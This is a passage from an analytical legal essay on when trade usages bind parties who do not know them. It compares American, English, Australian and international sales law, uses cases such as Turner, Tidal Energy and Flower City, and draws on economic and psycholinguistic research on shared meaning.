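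The judges quoted a nineteenth-century test under which "everybody in the trade" must contract on the basis of the custom. Their own version refers to everyone "making a contract in that situation". Con-Stan was not in the insurance trade but had bought insurance through a broker, so under the second wording the custom would also have to be well known among customers. The judges did not need to pursue this. Most of the evidence they discussed came from people in the industry, but they noted that several customers had paid again, in whole or in part, which suggested that those customers at least partly agreed with the insurers.

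### Notorious, certain and reasonable

English judges apply a similar test, under which a usage must be notorious, certain, reasonable and not contrary to law (Tyree, 2000, *Implied consent*). In *Cunliffe-Owen v. Teather and Greenwood* (1967), a stock exchange case, the judge explained that "certain" means clearly established, and "notorious" means so well known in the market that people who do business there contract on the basis of it.

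A practice can be common without meeting this standard. *The role and function of trade usage in modern international sales law* (Coetzee, 2015) describes two English cases that distinguish what traders do as a favour or for convenience from what they do because they think they must. In the second, *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust* (1989), a Libyan bank wanted to withdraw a dollar deposit of nearly $300 million from an American bank in London after the American president froze Libyan assets. The American bank argued that, by usage, such deposits could leave only through the clearing system in the United States, where the freeze applied. But its own expert testified that banks used that system for commercial convenience, and the judge held that the Libyan bank could have the money in cash.

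English courts enforce a usage only if traders already believe it binds them, a condition missing from the UCC's definition. The condition gives outsiders some protection, because an insider can't turn a convenient habit into an obligation just by showing that everyone follows it. As Coetzee points out, it is also slightly circular. If the practice already binds traders, their belief adds nothing, and if it doesn't, it becomes binding because they mistakenly thought it was.

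English law is less strict when a party offers a practice only to explain what the contract means. Solicitors Journal's *Cracking the Crema egg* describes a dispute between a stockbroking firm and Crema, an investment banker it had engaged to find investors for a client. Crema claimed his fee although the client had not paid the firm. Neither expert said there was a settled usage, but the judge accepted that sub-brokers in the City of London are generally paid after the broker, and used that market practice to help interpret the contract. The appeal court agreed. An insider may therefore have to meet a demanding test to add a term to a contract with an outsider, but an easier one to give a special meaning to a word already in it.

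### The tallow brokers

In *Robinson v. Mollett* (1875), Robinson, a Liverpool merchant, told a firm of London brokers to buy tallow, the animal fat used for soap and candles. London tallow brokers had a custom, well known in their market, of buying in bulk in their own names and then allotting part of the purchase to each client. Robinson did not know of the custom and refused to accept the tallow. The House of Lords decided in his favour.

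The custom probably made buying easier, but it would have made the broker a seller to Robinson instead of the agent he had asked for. A client hires a broker to buy as cheaply as possible, while a seller wants the highest price he can get. If a broker has bought tallow at 44 shillings and the market has fallen to 42, he has a reason to pass on his own stock at 44 instead of buying more for the client at 42.

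Justice Willes had explained the limit when the case was in a lower court, in a passage that an Indian judgment on Indian Kanoon later quoted. An agent may follow market usages on matters of detail even if the client has never heard of them, because an instruction that doesn't say how to do something implies permission to do it in the usual way. But a usage unknown to the client can't turn the client's broker into a seller.

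This is a useful addition to the test of notoriety. A merchant who sends an order to London expects the brokers to deal as London brokers do, and does not want to hear every detail. He also expects them to act in his interest. However well known a custom is within the tallow market, it is not reasonable to assume that a client who did not know of it had given up their loyalty.

The High Court of Australia dealt with a similar problem among sharebrokers in *Thornley v. Tilley* (1925). A client had told a broker to buy shares and "carry at 8 per cent". The court held that the broker could not deal in those shares on his own behalf and had to account to the client for any profit from doing so.

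### A practice the banks concealed

*Turner v. Royal Bank of Scotland* (1999) is the clearest English decision on who must know of a usage for it to be notorious. According to a law firm's note published by Mondaq, Turner's business and personal accounts with the bank became overdrawn. Over about two months in 1989, the bank gave unfavourable answers to eight enquiries from National Westminster Bank about his creditworthiness, all without his consent.

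A bank owes its customers a duty of confidentiality but may disclose information with their consent. Royal Bank of Scotland argued that Turner had consented by opening an account, because giving references was standard banking practice. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because a practice could not be notorious if banks concealed it from the customers it was supposed to bind. Turner had not known or been told of the practice, and the bank had gone to considerable lengths to hide it from customers. Lord Justice Thorpe called it "unacceptable" for banks to settle a practice among themselves, keep their customers ignorant of it and then hold them to it because every bank did the same.

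Justice Willes wrote in 1861 that a man who employs a banker is bound by the usage of bankers. *Bankers' References and the Bank's Duty of Confidentiality* (2000) calls this a half-truth that *Turner* exposed. Banks make banking practice, so it is fair to apply it between them, but a customer has no control over it and may not know it exists. Willes's opinion in the tallow case nine years later largely corrects his earlier statement. Giving a customer's confidential information to another bank is hardly a detail of how to carry out the customer's instructions.

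The bank's argument had some support. Bankers had long said that everybody knew about references, and an Australian High Court judge had described such enquiries in almost the same words. Tyree replies that what commercial lawyers and High Court judges know is not necessarily known to everyone. Anyone applying a test of notoriety may overestimate how widely a practice is known, because they have usually spent a career among people who know it. Tyree also notes that customers are taken to accept the delays in clearing a cheque, even though few understand the details. But a customer who pays in a cheque can at least see that the bank has to collect the money from somewhere.

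### A payment to the wrong account

Fifteen years later the Court of Appeal was less sympathetic to a customer. In *Tidal Energy v. Bank of Scotland* (2014), which the legal journal Hearsay describes, Tidal owed its supplier Design Craft £217,781.57. It filled in the bank's form for a same-day transfer, giving Design Craft's name and what it believed were the supplier's account number and sort code. A fraudster had supplied the numbers, which belonged to another company, Childfreedom. The bank sent the money to Childfreedom's account, and £217,000 of it was gone before anyone could stop it.

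Banks processed these transfers by number alone and did not check the name. Tidal did not know that, but two of the three judges held that the bank had followed Tidal's instructions. The Master of the Rolls, the court's senior judge, reasoned that the practice was not a secret and that a customer could have found out about it by asking. Lord Justice Tomlinson was less sure of that, but thought that Tidal had authorized the bank to use the transfer system in the usual way. Lord Justice Floyd dissented because he thought the evidence showed only that bankers knew of the practice, so it could not affect the meaning of a form the bank gave to customers.

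Tyree, in *Banking practice, clearing house rules and a payment gone wrong*, argues that the decision is inconsistent with *Turner*. The two cases can be partly reconciled, because in *Turner* the bank hid its practice and was trying to excuse a disclosure the customer had never requested, whereas Tidal had asked for a transfer. Tomlinson's reasoning resembles Willes's rule that an agent may do the job in the usual way. But it is odd to treat the identity of the person who receives £217,000 as a detail. The form had a space for the beneficiary's name and no warning that the bank would ignore the name.

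Floyd's view seems better. If a practice binds every customer who could have discovered it by asking, insiders need only avoid outright concealment, and customers must ask about things they have no reason to suspect. Booysen also criticizes the decision in *Trade Practices, Contract Doctrine and Consumer Protection*, arguing that the traditional requirements of certainty, notoriety and reasonableness exist partly to protect consumers and that the court did not apply them that way.

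Some other countries avoid part of the problem by limiting who can be held to a usage. Under section 346 of the German Commercial Code, judges must consider commercial usages between merchants, and Coetzee reports that these bind even a merchant who does not know them. South African judges ask whether the usage is so notorious within a branch of trade that anyone in that branch must have meant to include it. Neither approach helps much in deciding which branch a merchant belongs to. By contrast, Coetzee cites reports that in Switzerland and Sweden a usage unknown to one party does not become part of the contract.

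### The sales convention

The United Nations sales convention combines a test of how well known the usage is with a test of what the parties knew or should have known. Article 9(2), which *Unification of Sales Law* (Farnsworth, 1984) prints alongside the UCC's rule, treats parties as having impliedly adopted a usage of which they "knew or ought to have known", unless they agree otherwise. In international trade, the usage must also be widely known to, and regularly observed by, parties to contracts of that type in the particular trade.

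Under the UCC, either membership or awareness is enough, but the convention requires both of its conditions. The party must have known or had reason to know of the usage, and the usage must be established in international trade. The parties can still adopt a lesser-known usage by agreement under article 9(1).

The knowledge condition was a political compromise. According to Coetzee, developing and socialist countries feared that the convention would bind their traders to developed-world usages those traders knew little or nothing about. The final text protects them less than they might have hoped, because if everyone in an export trade follows a usage, a judge will probably say that even a new exporter who did not know it ought to have known. The condition is most useful to a party at the edge of the trade, such as a manufacturer that normally buys materials through a dealer and has just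 made its first purchase from abroad.

Some judges have overlooked the condition. Coetzee quotes a 2002 New York federal decision stating that the usages of the industry are automatically part of any contract under the convention unless the parties expressly exclude them. That misreads article 9(2), though the error would often make no difference when both parties are established dealers.

Commentators also disagree about local usages. Trans-Lex's *Trade usages* (2016), a statement of principles from the University of Cologne, closely follows the article's wording. Its commentary excludes domestic and local usages because a usage must be known and observed in international trade. Coetzee, following several commentaries on the convention, accepts a domestic usage if it is widely known in the trade and regularly applied to international sales. The second view is more sensible. If every foreign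 buyer of grain at a certain port accepts the port's method of weighing, it should not matter that the method is used nowhere else. But a foreign buyer has no reason to expect a method that the port uses only for local buyers.

Courts in Frankfurt and Basel have had to consider usage when deciding what a trader's silence means. In some countries, a merchant who does not object to a letter confirming a deal on slightly different terms may be taken to have accepted those terms. This usage is especially awkward for a foreigner, who can become bound by doing nothing. In a case about steel plates, a Helsinki appeal court recognized a usage requiring the buyer to give the seller a chance to be present when the goods are checked. A buyer who did not know this might fail to comply even after examining the steel promptly and carefully.

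### The UNIDROIT Principles

The International Institute for the Unification of Private Law (UNIDROIT) publishes the Principles of International Commercial Contracts. Parties can choose the Principles to govern a contract, though they are not a treaty. Article 1.9(2) keeps the convention's requirement that a usage be widely known and regularly observed in international trade, but drops the words "knew or ought to have known". Instead, it makes an exception where applying the usage would be unreasonable.

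As Coetzee explains, the exception covers a usage that is reasonable in general but unreasonable in the circumstances of a particular case. The official comments give the example of a trade in which a buyer can't complain of defects unless a recognized inspection agency has certified them. If the only such agency at the port is on strike and bringing in another would be far too expensive, the buyer may complain without a certificate.

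The buyer in that example may know the usage, so the exception differs from the knowledge test. Ignorance alone probably can't make a usage unreasonable, or there would have been little point in removing the test. But it might count along with other facts, for instance if the seller knew that the buyer had misunderstood and said nothing.

Several European drafts go further. The Principles of European Contract Law bind parties to a usage that people "in the same situation as the parties" would consider applicable, unless that would be unreasonable. The usage need not be known or observed in international trade. The wording is still fairly favorable to outsiders, because it lets a judge consider what others in the outsider's position would think, not only what insiders think.

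### Why traders are bound without real knowledge

Coetzee explains all these rules mainly by what one professional may expect of another. People who enter a trade are presumed to carry out their contracts with reasonable skill, which includes learning how the trade works. Usages also save the parties from negotiating the same terms every time, and a party who dislikes a usage can exclude it. Trans-Lex also relies on the presumption that international businessmen are competent.

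This is persuasive for a dealer in the trade, but for few others. A competent furniture maker may not know how sawmills measure wood, and nobody can exclude a usage they have never heard of. Coetzee's article covers only sales between merchants. Coetzee also concedes that judges sometimes attribute an intention to a newcomer who would certainly have rejected the usage if he had known of it, and suggests that the judge is then imposing the usage as a rule of law and calling it agreement. It would be better to admit this, because the insider would then have to explain why the rule is fair to someone who did not agree to it.

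### One order for planks under five tests

Suppose a furniture maker orders £90,000 worth of "planks 50 mm thick" directly from a foreign sawmill. The mills in that country measure planks before drying them, and these planks have shrunk to 46 mm by the time they arrive. They are 8 per cent thinner than the buyer expected, a shortfall worth about £7,200 at the contract price. Nearly all the mills' foreign customers are timber merchants, who know about the practice and allow for it. The furniture maker has previously bought only from merchants, who quote the dried thickness, and has never heard of the practice.

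Under the UCC, the mill would first argue that the buyer is engaged in the timber trade. If a judge defined the trade as broadly as the Fifth Circuit seems to have done for the fabric shops in *Foxco*, the mill would win. Otherwise the mill would have to show that the buyer should have been aware of the practice, which is hard on a first direct purchase. Farnsworth found that American courts had rarely held a party to the usage of a trade it was not engaged in, so the buyer would probably win.

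The Australian test is worse for the buyer. If the relevant situation is buying directly from a mill, nearly everyone in it knows and accepts the practice, so the buyer's ignorance is irrelevant. The buyer would need to persuade the judge to consider furniture makers separately, since the practice is not well known among them. The buyer could also argue that the custom contradicts the express figure of 50 mm, though the mill would reply that the custom only explains how to measure the 50 mm.

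In England the mill would argue that the dispute is about what "50 mm" means, so that it could rely on a general market practice without proving a notorious usage. It would cite *Tidal Energy* and point out that the buyer could have found out by asking. The buyer would rely on *Turner* and on Floyd's dissent. The mill has the better chance because the mills concealed nothing, but a judge could reasonably hold that a customer who reads a measurement in millimetres has no reason to ask what it means.

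Under the convention, the mill can show that the practice is widely known and regularly observed in export sales of this type, but it must also show that this buyer ought to have known of it. The buyer has a fair chance of winning on that point, depending on whether the judge expects it to know what a timber merchant would know or what a furniture maker would. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, the buyer can't argue that it had no reason to know of the practice. It would have to show that applying the practice would be unreasonable, and it might succeed if it had sent the mill drawings of frames that only a 50 mm plank would fit.

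If the buyer is a new timber merchant instead, the mill should win under all five tests, as long as the practice is that well established. If a quarter of the mills measure after drying, the tests again give different results. The American definition requires only regular observance, so the new merchant might still be bound. An Australian judge could well find that the mill had not met the high standard of proof in *Con-Stan*, and would then decide for the merchant without asking what he knew.

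## Whose meaning prevails, and whether the ignorant should be bound

Even if the sawmill's way of measuring does not bind the furniture maker, the furniture maker still has to show that the mill promised planks 50 mm thick when dry, which the mill never meant to do. Under section 201 of the Restatement, the answer depends on what each party knew about the other's meaning.

### Comparing what each side knew

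A judge applying section 201 first asks whether the parties attached the same meaning to the term. If they did, that meaning governs, even if nobody else would read the words that way. In one of the drafters' examples, reprinted by Open Casebook, a bridge contractor charges by the square yard of "concrete surface included in the bridge deck". A deck has sides and an underside, but the estimates included only the top. If both parties understood the phrase to mean only the top surface, the contractor can charge only for that.

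If the parties meant different things, the judge looks at what they knew when they made the agreement. One party's meaning prevails if that party did not know of any different meaning and the other party knew what the first one meant. If that does not decide it, the judge applies the same test to what each party had reason to know. If neither test favors one side, neither party has to accept the other's meaning, and there may be no contract.

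| What the parties knew | Whose meaning prevails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both meant the same thing | The shared meaning | Landlord and tenant both count cooking electricity as "fuel" |
| One knew the other's meaning, and the other did not know of any difference | The unaware party's | The landlord counts electricity as fuel, knows the tenant does not, and says nothing |
| Neither knew, and only one had reason to know | That of the party with no reason to know | An insurer prints an underwriters' term in a form for the public, and a customer reads it in its ordinary sense |
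| Each knew the other's meaning | Neither's | Two dealers know they disagree about "chicken", and each signs hoping to win any dispute |
| Neither knew, but both had reason to know | Neither's | A printer and a publisher each overlook a letter in which the other explains "copies" |
| Neither knew or had reason to know | Neither's | A buyer and a seller of cotton have different ships in mind, both named *Peerless* |

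Actual knowledge counts against a party more than carelessness does. Suppose the mill knows that the furniture maker expects 50 mm of dry wood, and the furniture maker has not read a brochure that explains how mills measure. The brochure gave the furniture maker reason to know the mill's meaning, but the furniture maker's meaning prevails because the mill knew of the mistake and could have corrected it, but said nothing.

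The section fits less well when someone signs a phrase he knows he does not understand, as a customer might with "wall count, solid measure". He has reason to know that the mason means something particular, so he can't insist on his own guess. But he may have no information from which to infer the mason's meaning, and then, on a strict reading, that meaning does not prevail either. A judge would probably hold the customer to the mason's meaning anyway, as the North Carolina court did in *Long*. That seems fair, because the customer knew he needed to ask.

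Section 201 also has no test of membership in a trade. Section 222(3), like the UCC rule in the *Sales and Leases Outline*, can bind a party to a usage of its own trade that it did not know. A judge who starts from section 222(3) will therefore tend to hold a newcomer to the trade's meaning, while one who starts from section 201 will ask whether the newcomer had reason to know it. The rest of this dispute is about which starting point is fairer.

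### Two ships and no contract

In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864) the seller agreed to supply 125 bales of Indian cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". One ship named *Peerless* left Bombay in October and another in December. The seller offered the cotton from the December ship, and the buyer refused it, saying he had meant the October one. The seller argued that the ship's name hardly mattered, since the contract named the ship only so that the deal would end if it sank.

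The English judges decided for the buyer on the written pleadings, without a trial and before anyone had established what either man knew about the two ships. They gave no reasons, so later lawyers had to supply a theory for the decision. Gurfein quotes another federal judge's view that the essence of the case was that neither party had reason to know of the "latent ambiguity", an ambiguity that nothing in the document reveals.

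American judges reached the same result in *Kyle v. Kavanagh* (1869), where the land for sale was on Prospect Street and the town had two streets of that name. A century later, the court also found no contract in *Oswald v. Allen*, where a Swiss collector had agreed to pay $50,000 for an American woman's Swiss coins. He thought he was buying all of them, but she meant only those in her Swiss collection, not the Swiss coins she kept in a separate collection of rarities.

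This solution fits proper names most easily, because a judge has no reason to prefer one ship to the other. A trade usage usually competes with an ordinary meaning, which gives the judge a starting point, and the circumstances often gave one side more warning than the other. Mutual misunderstandings about trade terms should therefore be less common than disagreements about them.

Also, calling off the contract is cheap only if it happens early. The cotton buyer had not accepted the December cotton, but the chickens in *Frigaliment* had already crossed the Atlantic.

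### What the painters won

*Flower City* shows that a newcomer may gain little by escaping a usage. The painting firm sued for damages because Gumina, the builder, had canceled the contract before any painting began. The trial judge held that the contract covered the whole project and that the painters had broken it by asking for extra pay.

Gurfein rejected that reading because he would not hold a beginner to the Rochester usage. But without the usage, he thought the document supported both sides' interpretations. The painters had reasonably relied on the word "units", and the builder had reasonably relied on the trade's practice and on a price close to its whole painting budget. Since "it takes two to make a contract", the builder was not bound either. The painting firm had expected a profit of about $60,000 and recovered nothing.

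This solution spared Gurfein a difficult question. If he had found a contract on the builder's terms, he would have had to decide whether asking for more money was a refusal to perform and, if so, whether it was serious enough to justify canceling at once.

However, he dealt too quickly with what the builder had reason to know. Gumina had recruited a firm with no record of large construction jobs, and the price schedule listed only apartments. If Gumina had reason to know that such a firm might take the schedule literally, and the painters had no reason to know of the usage, the painters' meaning would prevail under section 201. The strongest evidence for Gumina is the price, since few builders would expect to spend nearly all their painting budget on the apartments alone.

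Judge Oakes would have enforced the painters' reading on different grounds. He construed the contract against the builder, which had prepared it and told the painters what form to use for their proposal. The schedule referred to "the painting" of the project, not to all the painting, and then listed prices for one-, two-, three- and four-bedroom units. Oakes thought these specific terms should govern the general words above them. Section 203 of the Restatement also gives specific terms more weight than general ones.

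The builder could answer that the contract also incorporated specifications for exterior work, which would be pointless if the contract covered only interiors. Oakes took the specifications to control matters such as the type of paint and how to apply it, not to enlarge the area to be painted. His reading is more persuasive. Builders write specifications for a whole project, and the comments to section 203 recognize that a standard document may include provisions that do not suit every deal.

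Oakes also relied on testimony by the painters' president, Michael Ellison. According to Ellison, Gumina had said before the bid that the public hallways would be brick and would not need paint. Ellison also testified that about a year after signing, Gumina's field superintendent asked for the painters' copy of the contract so that he could add a page. The superintendent allegedly said that he "didn't think the exteriors or the common interior hallways were included". Gumina never called the superintendent as a witness. Oakes took this to mean that Gumina had made its own mistake and then tried to change the deal.

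Gurfein replied that the trial judge had presumably disbelieved Ellison, because the judge described the added page as a "reminder" of existing obligations. That is a lot to infer from one word. If the superintendent did say this, it suggests that the builder's staff read the contract as the painters did, though it is weaker evidence of what the company meant when it signed. The judges would have done better to send the case back for a clear finding.

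Under both opinions, the usage did not bind the painters. Oakes added in a footnote that evidence of the usage might be admissible in general but not against this firm. The opinions differ on whether a builder that fails to explain a usage should only lose the benefit of it or should have to perform the contract as the beginner understood it.

### Whether silence is consent

Judges who bind an ignorant party often say that the party must have accepted the usage. Under the UCC's official comments, which Bernstein quotes, judges should read a contract assuming that usages "were taken for granted when the document was phrased". The reasoning is that people in a trade follow its usages, that anyone making a contract in that trade knows this, and that a person who knows of a usage and does not exclude it has agreed to it.

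The last step is sound for dealers who both know that 49.5 per cent protein counts as 50, because they have no need to write it down. But the reasoning fails for someone who has never heard of the usage, because that person could not take it for granted or decide to exclude it. Saying that the law "presumes" knowledge does not solve this problem once the judge accepts that the person was ignorant.

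Even insiders may not share the meaning of a trade term. *The Myth Of Trade Usages* (Bernstein, 2018) describes how American trade associations in the early twentieth century tried to write down their customs for use in arbitration. Hay dealers could not agree on what a "bale" was. A large bale in New York differed from a large bale in the West, and some dealers defined a bale by size while others went by weight.

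Textile merchants had worked within three blocks of lower Manhattan for over thirty years and had every chance to develop a common vocabulary, yet they could not agree on the meaning of "first quality", the phrase that later caught Fabric World by surprise. They argued for 18 years before they produced a 39-page set of rules, and disputes over key terms took another 20 years to begin to subside. A retailer from another state could hardly have consented to a meaning that the merchants were still arguing about.

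A defender of presumed consent can reply that people often agree to terms they do not know. A client who hires a London broker accepts the ordinary way of carrying out the order without hearing the details. This reply works for anyone who realizes they are accepting the trade's way of doing things. A company selling its first potatoes to a chip factory knows it is entering an unfamiliar business. But a householder who reads "32 cents a yard" thinks he has understood the whole price, so he has not agreed to leave any of it to the plasterers' usage.

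Consent is also a limited justification when the usage adds a term. *Democratic Defaults* (Stone, 2026) cites legal scholar Richard Craswell's argument that theories basing contract law on promises give no guidance on how judges should fill gaps. A promise to sell asphalt at the posted price may explain why Shell had to deliver asphalt, but not why it should hold its old price for some jobs, unless it knew that its customers expected this. A judge needs some other reason to bind a supplier that did not know.

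### Whether the insider was entitled to rely on it

The other party's reliance is a better reason for binding the ignorant party, because it doesn't require pretending that he knew the usage. A builder who reads a painter's bid in the usual way may use it to set his own price for the whole project. If the painter meant something narrower, the builder has to pay the difference and can't pass it on.

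This argument depends on whether the builder was entitled to expect the painter to follow the usage. A builder normally is, since he can't examine what every bidder knows. But the expectation is much less reasonable when he can see that the bidder is a beginner. Gumina knew it had not hired an established subcontractor, and the potato buyer in *Heggblade* knew its supplier had never sold processing potatoes.

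An insider still has some case when the outsider is visibly inexperienced. A buyer may know that a supplier is new and still expect it to make inquiries before promising 100,000 sacks. That expectation is stronger if the supplier has hired a veteran, as HMT did before signing the formal contracts.

The outsider may have relied on the contract too. The furniture maker might have promised a customer frames of a certain strength, expecting the planks to be 50 mm thick. Reliance then supports both sides equally, so the judge has to return to what each party had reason to know.

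An insider can also invent his reliance on the usage afterwards, or misremember it as greater than it was. Bernstein reports that in just over half of the UCC trials in which the court found a usage, the only evidence of it came from the parties or their employees. In a Montana case about used farm machinery, two of the defendant's employees established the usage. One had worked with farm machinery for forty years, but his only testimony about the usage's scope was to answer "no" when a lawyer asked whether sellers customarily gave warranties on used combines.

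Early drafts of the UCC would have referred questions about usage to a panel of merchant experts, partly because Karl Llewellyn, its principal drafter, expected a seller's witness to be the seller's "man". The final UCC has no such panel. A party who did not know of a usage therefore risks losing because the other side's staff briefly described it, and is badly placed to contradict them.

### Who should speak first

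Economists who study contracts focus less on what the parties consented to than on who could have avoided the misunderstanding more easily. The usual argument for binding newcomers is that they can learn a trade's vocabulary once and use it for years, whereas an insider would have to explain the same words in every contract, mostly to people who already knew them.

A simple comparison shows when that is right. Suppose a share $q$ of a plasterer's customers does not know that he charges for doors and windows, and he can't tell which customers they are. He can add an explanation to every quotation at a cost of $e$ each. Otherwise, each customer who does not know has to ask about all $n$ words that might have a special meaning, at a cost of $a$ per question. Explaining is cheaper when

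$$e < q \times n \times a$$

If an explanation costs $1, a fifth of customers are ignorant, and each of them would have to ask 20 questions at $2 each, the right-hand side is $8. That is more than the $1 explanation, so the plasterer should explain.

The answer changes if the plasterer's customers are builders and a fifth of them are new firms that will each make 50 such contracts. A new firm might learn the trade's vocabulary for $100, or $2 a contract. Averaged over all the builders, that is 40 cents a contract, less than the $1 it costs to explain every time. But if the plasterer can see which firms are new, he needs to explain only to them, which lowers the average cost of explaining to 20 cents and makes it the cheaper option again.

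The comparison leaves out how easily each side would notice the problem. An ignorant party does not know which word to ask about. Insiders also have trouble noticing it, because people tend to overestimate how widely others share their meanings, but they at least know the meaning they intend.

A default rule is a term that the law supplies when the parties have not chosen their own. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that judges should sometimes supply a term that the better-informed party would not want, to give that party a reason to disclose what it knows before signing. They called this a penalty default. Until then, most economists had argued that judges should supply whatever term most parties would have wanted.

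They illustrated it with *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a broken mill shaft late and the mill stood idle. A carrier in that position does not have to pay for unusual losses that the customer never mentioned. Only the mill owner knows how much a delay will cost him, and the rule encourages him to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

The same reasoning supports enforcing the ordinary meaning against an insider who deals with an ignorant outsider. If the mills want to sell planks by their wet thickness, they can say "measured before drying". A rule that favored the mills would give them no reason to disclose how they measure, and the furniture maker would have reason to ask only if they suspected that the mills' meaning differed from the ordinary one.

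Finding no contract gives an insider a much weaker incentive to explain the usage. Gumina wanted to be rid of the painters, so Gurfein's solution did it no harm. A builder in that position could leave a usage unexplained, keep the contract if the newcomer accepted the trade's reading, and escape it if the newcomer did not. Oakes's rule would have made Gumina pay for failing to explain. An outsider could abuse Oakes's rule by pretending to be ignorant, but a judge can limit this by asking what the outsider had reason to know as well as what he says he knew.

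Posner's *The Law and Economics of Contract Interpretation* (2004) analyzes mutual mistake and contra proferentem as trade-offs of this kind. Posner also emphasizes that the best rule depends on who applies it, since jurors, arbitrators and judges differ. This matters for trade usage because arbitrators from the trade are less likely than a jury to enforce a usage that does not exist, so binding an ignorant party is more defensible when they decide the case.

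### What a beginner can learn

Coetzee makes the remaining argument for binding newcomers, which is that a professional's competence includes knowing how the trade works. A painter who can't read a painting contract puts the builder at risk, just like one who can't mix paint.

A painter can be skilled at the work without being familiar with the trade's contracts, as Gurfein recognized in *Flower City*. He can learn to paint well by working on houses and never find out how Rochester builders divide the work on an apartment project. If unwritten usages bind such painters from their first large contract, established firms gain an advantage unrelated to the quality of their painting.

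How serious this burden is depends on whether a beginner can learn the usages by trying. A lumber "2x4" is not two inches by four, and Bernstein found that for a long time dealers did not agree on its real size. It differed between the West and the South, between wet and dry wood, and between the mill and the lumber yard. A newcomer who asked three dealers in 1950 could have received three different answers. The trade associations eventually asked the federal government to set a standard, which it issued in 1964.

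Bernstein's survey of grain and feed traders around Amarillo, Texas, in the late 1990s supports the same conclusion. In the survey, 72 per cent of the traders said there were unwritten practices they expected their trading partners to follow, but at first none could give an example. After further questions, 65 per cent gave one. Half of these examples were already in the industry's written rules, and most of the others were maxims such as "My word is my bond."

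This weakens the advice that a beginner should simply ask a veteran, because the veteran may not be able to describe the practice until someone breaks it. It does not prove that the traders had no usages, since people follow many rules they can't state on request, including the grammar of their own language.

Excusing beginners can also hurt them. A builder who knows that a court may find no contract with a new painter has good reason to hire an established firm or to offer the new one less. Enforcing the beginner's reading, as Oakes wanted, might make builders even more reluctant. But a builder can avoid the risk by stating what the job includes. In March 1974 Gumina typed a note on a copy of its contract with Flower City saying that the work included the exteriors and the community building. The same note in April 1973 would have prevented most of the dispute.

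## How well people and language models judge whether a meaning is shared

Gumina had no reason to explain its contract in April 1973 unless someone there noticed that a new painting firm might misread it. Psychologists have tested how well people notice possible misreadings, and computer scientists have begun to run comparable tests on language models, which also have to work out what someone means by a word before acting on it. The experiments mostly concern names, insurance terms and vague instructions rather than trade usages, so they apply to a case like *Flower City* only by analogy.

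### Finding out what a stranger knows

In *Common ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) says that people guess what a stranger knows largely from the groups the stranger belongs to. Someone who meets an ophthalmologist assumes she knows the anatomy of the eye, even if he knows none of it himself. Clark also describes "communal lexicons", the sets of word meanings that members of a group take for granted among themselves. Many of these words also have everyday meanings. To a botanist, "fruit" means the ripened ovary of a seed-bearing plant, whether or not anyone would want to eat it, so two botanists talking about fruit have to establish which sense they are using.

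In 1987 Isaacs and Clark asked pairs of people with different knowledge of New York to match pictures of its landmarks. A New Yorker might call one "the Chrysler Building", but a visitor might need to hear that it is the tower with the pointed steel top. A speaker who is unsure whether the listener knows the name can give both the name and the description.

The pairs became more efficient as they referred to the same things again, as several other studies also found. One of these, *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), quotes a pair who needed 54 words and six turns for one figure on the first trial, 11 words and two turns by the third, and only four words by the sixth. So people who keep talking adjust to each other quickly. A newcomer signing a first contract has not had that practice, and a written bid may give neither side a chance to ask what the other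 means.

Speakers also adjust to what they have learned about a listener in advance. *What's in a Name?* (Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus, 2016) describes experiments by Gorman and colleagues in which one participant learned invented names for imaginary creatures, only some of which the partner knew. Participants who had learned the shared names alongside their partner were good at avoiding the names the partner did not know. Those who had learned alone, and had only been told by the experimenter what the partner knew, did worse. A third group, who had learned the shared names with somebody else, did nearly as well as the first group but added descriptions much more often, even to names the partner knew.

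The third group is most like a trader, who learns the vocabulary from colleagues and then uses it with strangers. People in that position seem to explain too much when they realize they are unsure whether the other person knows a word. An insider who explains nothing has probably not considered the question.

Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus then tested whether people can use a partner's choice of one word to judge which other words the partner knows. Two people became experts in a role-playing game by studying it for three weeks, until they made no mistakes in quizzes on its creatures. They played it with 32 novices, most of whom never reached the final stages. Since some stages always came before others, a novice who knew a creature's name from a late stage probably knew the names from earlier stages too. The experts' estimates of what a partner knew were more accurate when they could use the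 partner's choice of words. Two people are too few to show much about experts in general, but in a second experiment, participants who heard a partner use one name with a description also inferred which other names the partner was likely to know.

The inference works for traders only if outsiders don't use the same words. Suppose nine in ten of a sawmill's new customers are timber merchants, who know how mills measure planks, and one in ten is an outsider. Half the outsiders send drawings that need planks of exactly 50 mm, but only one merchant in twenty does. After receiving such drawings, the mill should put the chance that it is dealing with an outsider at

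$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.53$$

The drawings raise the estimate from 10 per cent to about 53. But merchants and outsiders both write "planks 50 mm thick", and if they do so equally often, the phrase leaves the estimate at 10 per cent. "Chicken" and "thousand" are words of this kind. By contrast, nobody could use one of the experiments' invented names by accident. The experiments therefore show how well people do when vocabulary reveals who is a novice, which it often doesn't in a dispute about a trade usage.

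Without such evidence, people tend to assume that others know what they know. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, but Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus argue that it may be a rational starting point, since people mostly talk to others who resemble them. This is a fair defense of a dealer who uses trade terms with an unknown customer, but it gives little support to the potato buyer in *Heggblade*, who knew that his supplier was a newcomer.

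People can judge very accurately which facts are better known than others. Clark reports a study by Fussell and Krauss in which students at Columbia University looked at pictures of 15 public figures and rated how many other students would recognize them. Their ratings correlated at 0.95 with how many actually did. They expected almost everyone to know Woody Allen, whom 93 per cent could name, and few to know the financier Carl Icahn, whom 7 per cent could name.

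A correlation measures whether the students put the pictures in the right order, not whether their estimates were too high or too low. A student who guessed 20 percentage points too high for every picture would still score a perfect 1. The same study also found errors in the size of the estimates. About half the students could name General Alexander Haig, and they thought he was much easier to recognize than the other half did. Similarly, a mason may be right that fewer customers understand "wall count" than "brick" and still overestimate how many understand either term.

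### How many people read a contract the same way

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, measured this error for contract terms. False consensus bias is the tendency to think one's own view is more common than it is. The researchers recruited 120 people from the line at a park concession stand, in return for a $2 donation to charity, and gave each person one of two insurance disputes.

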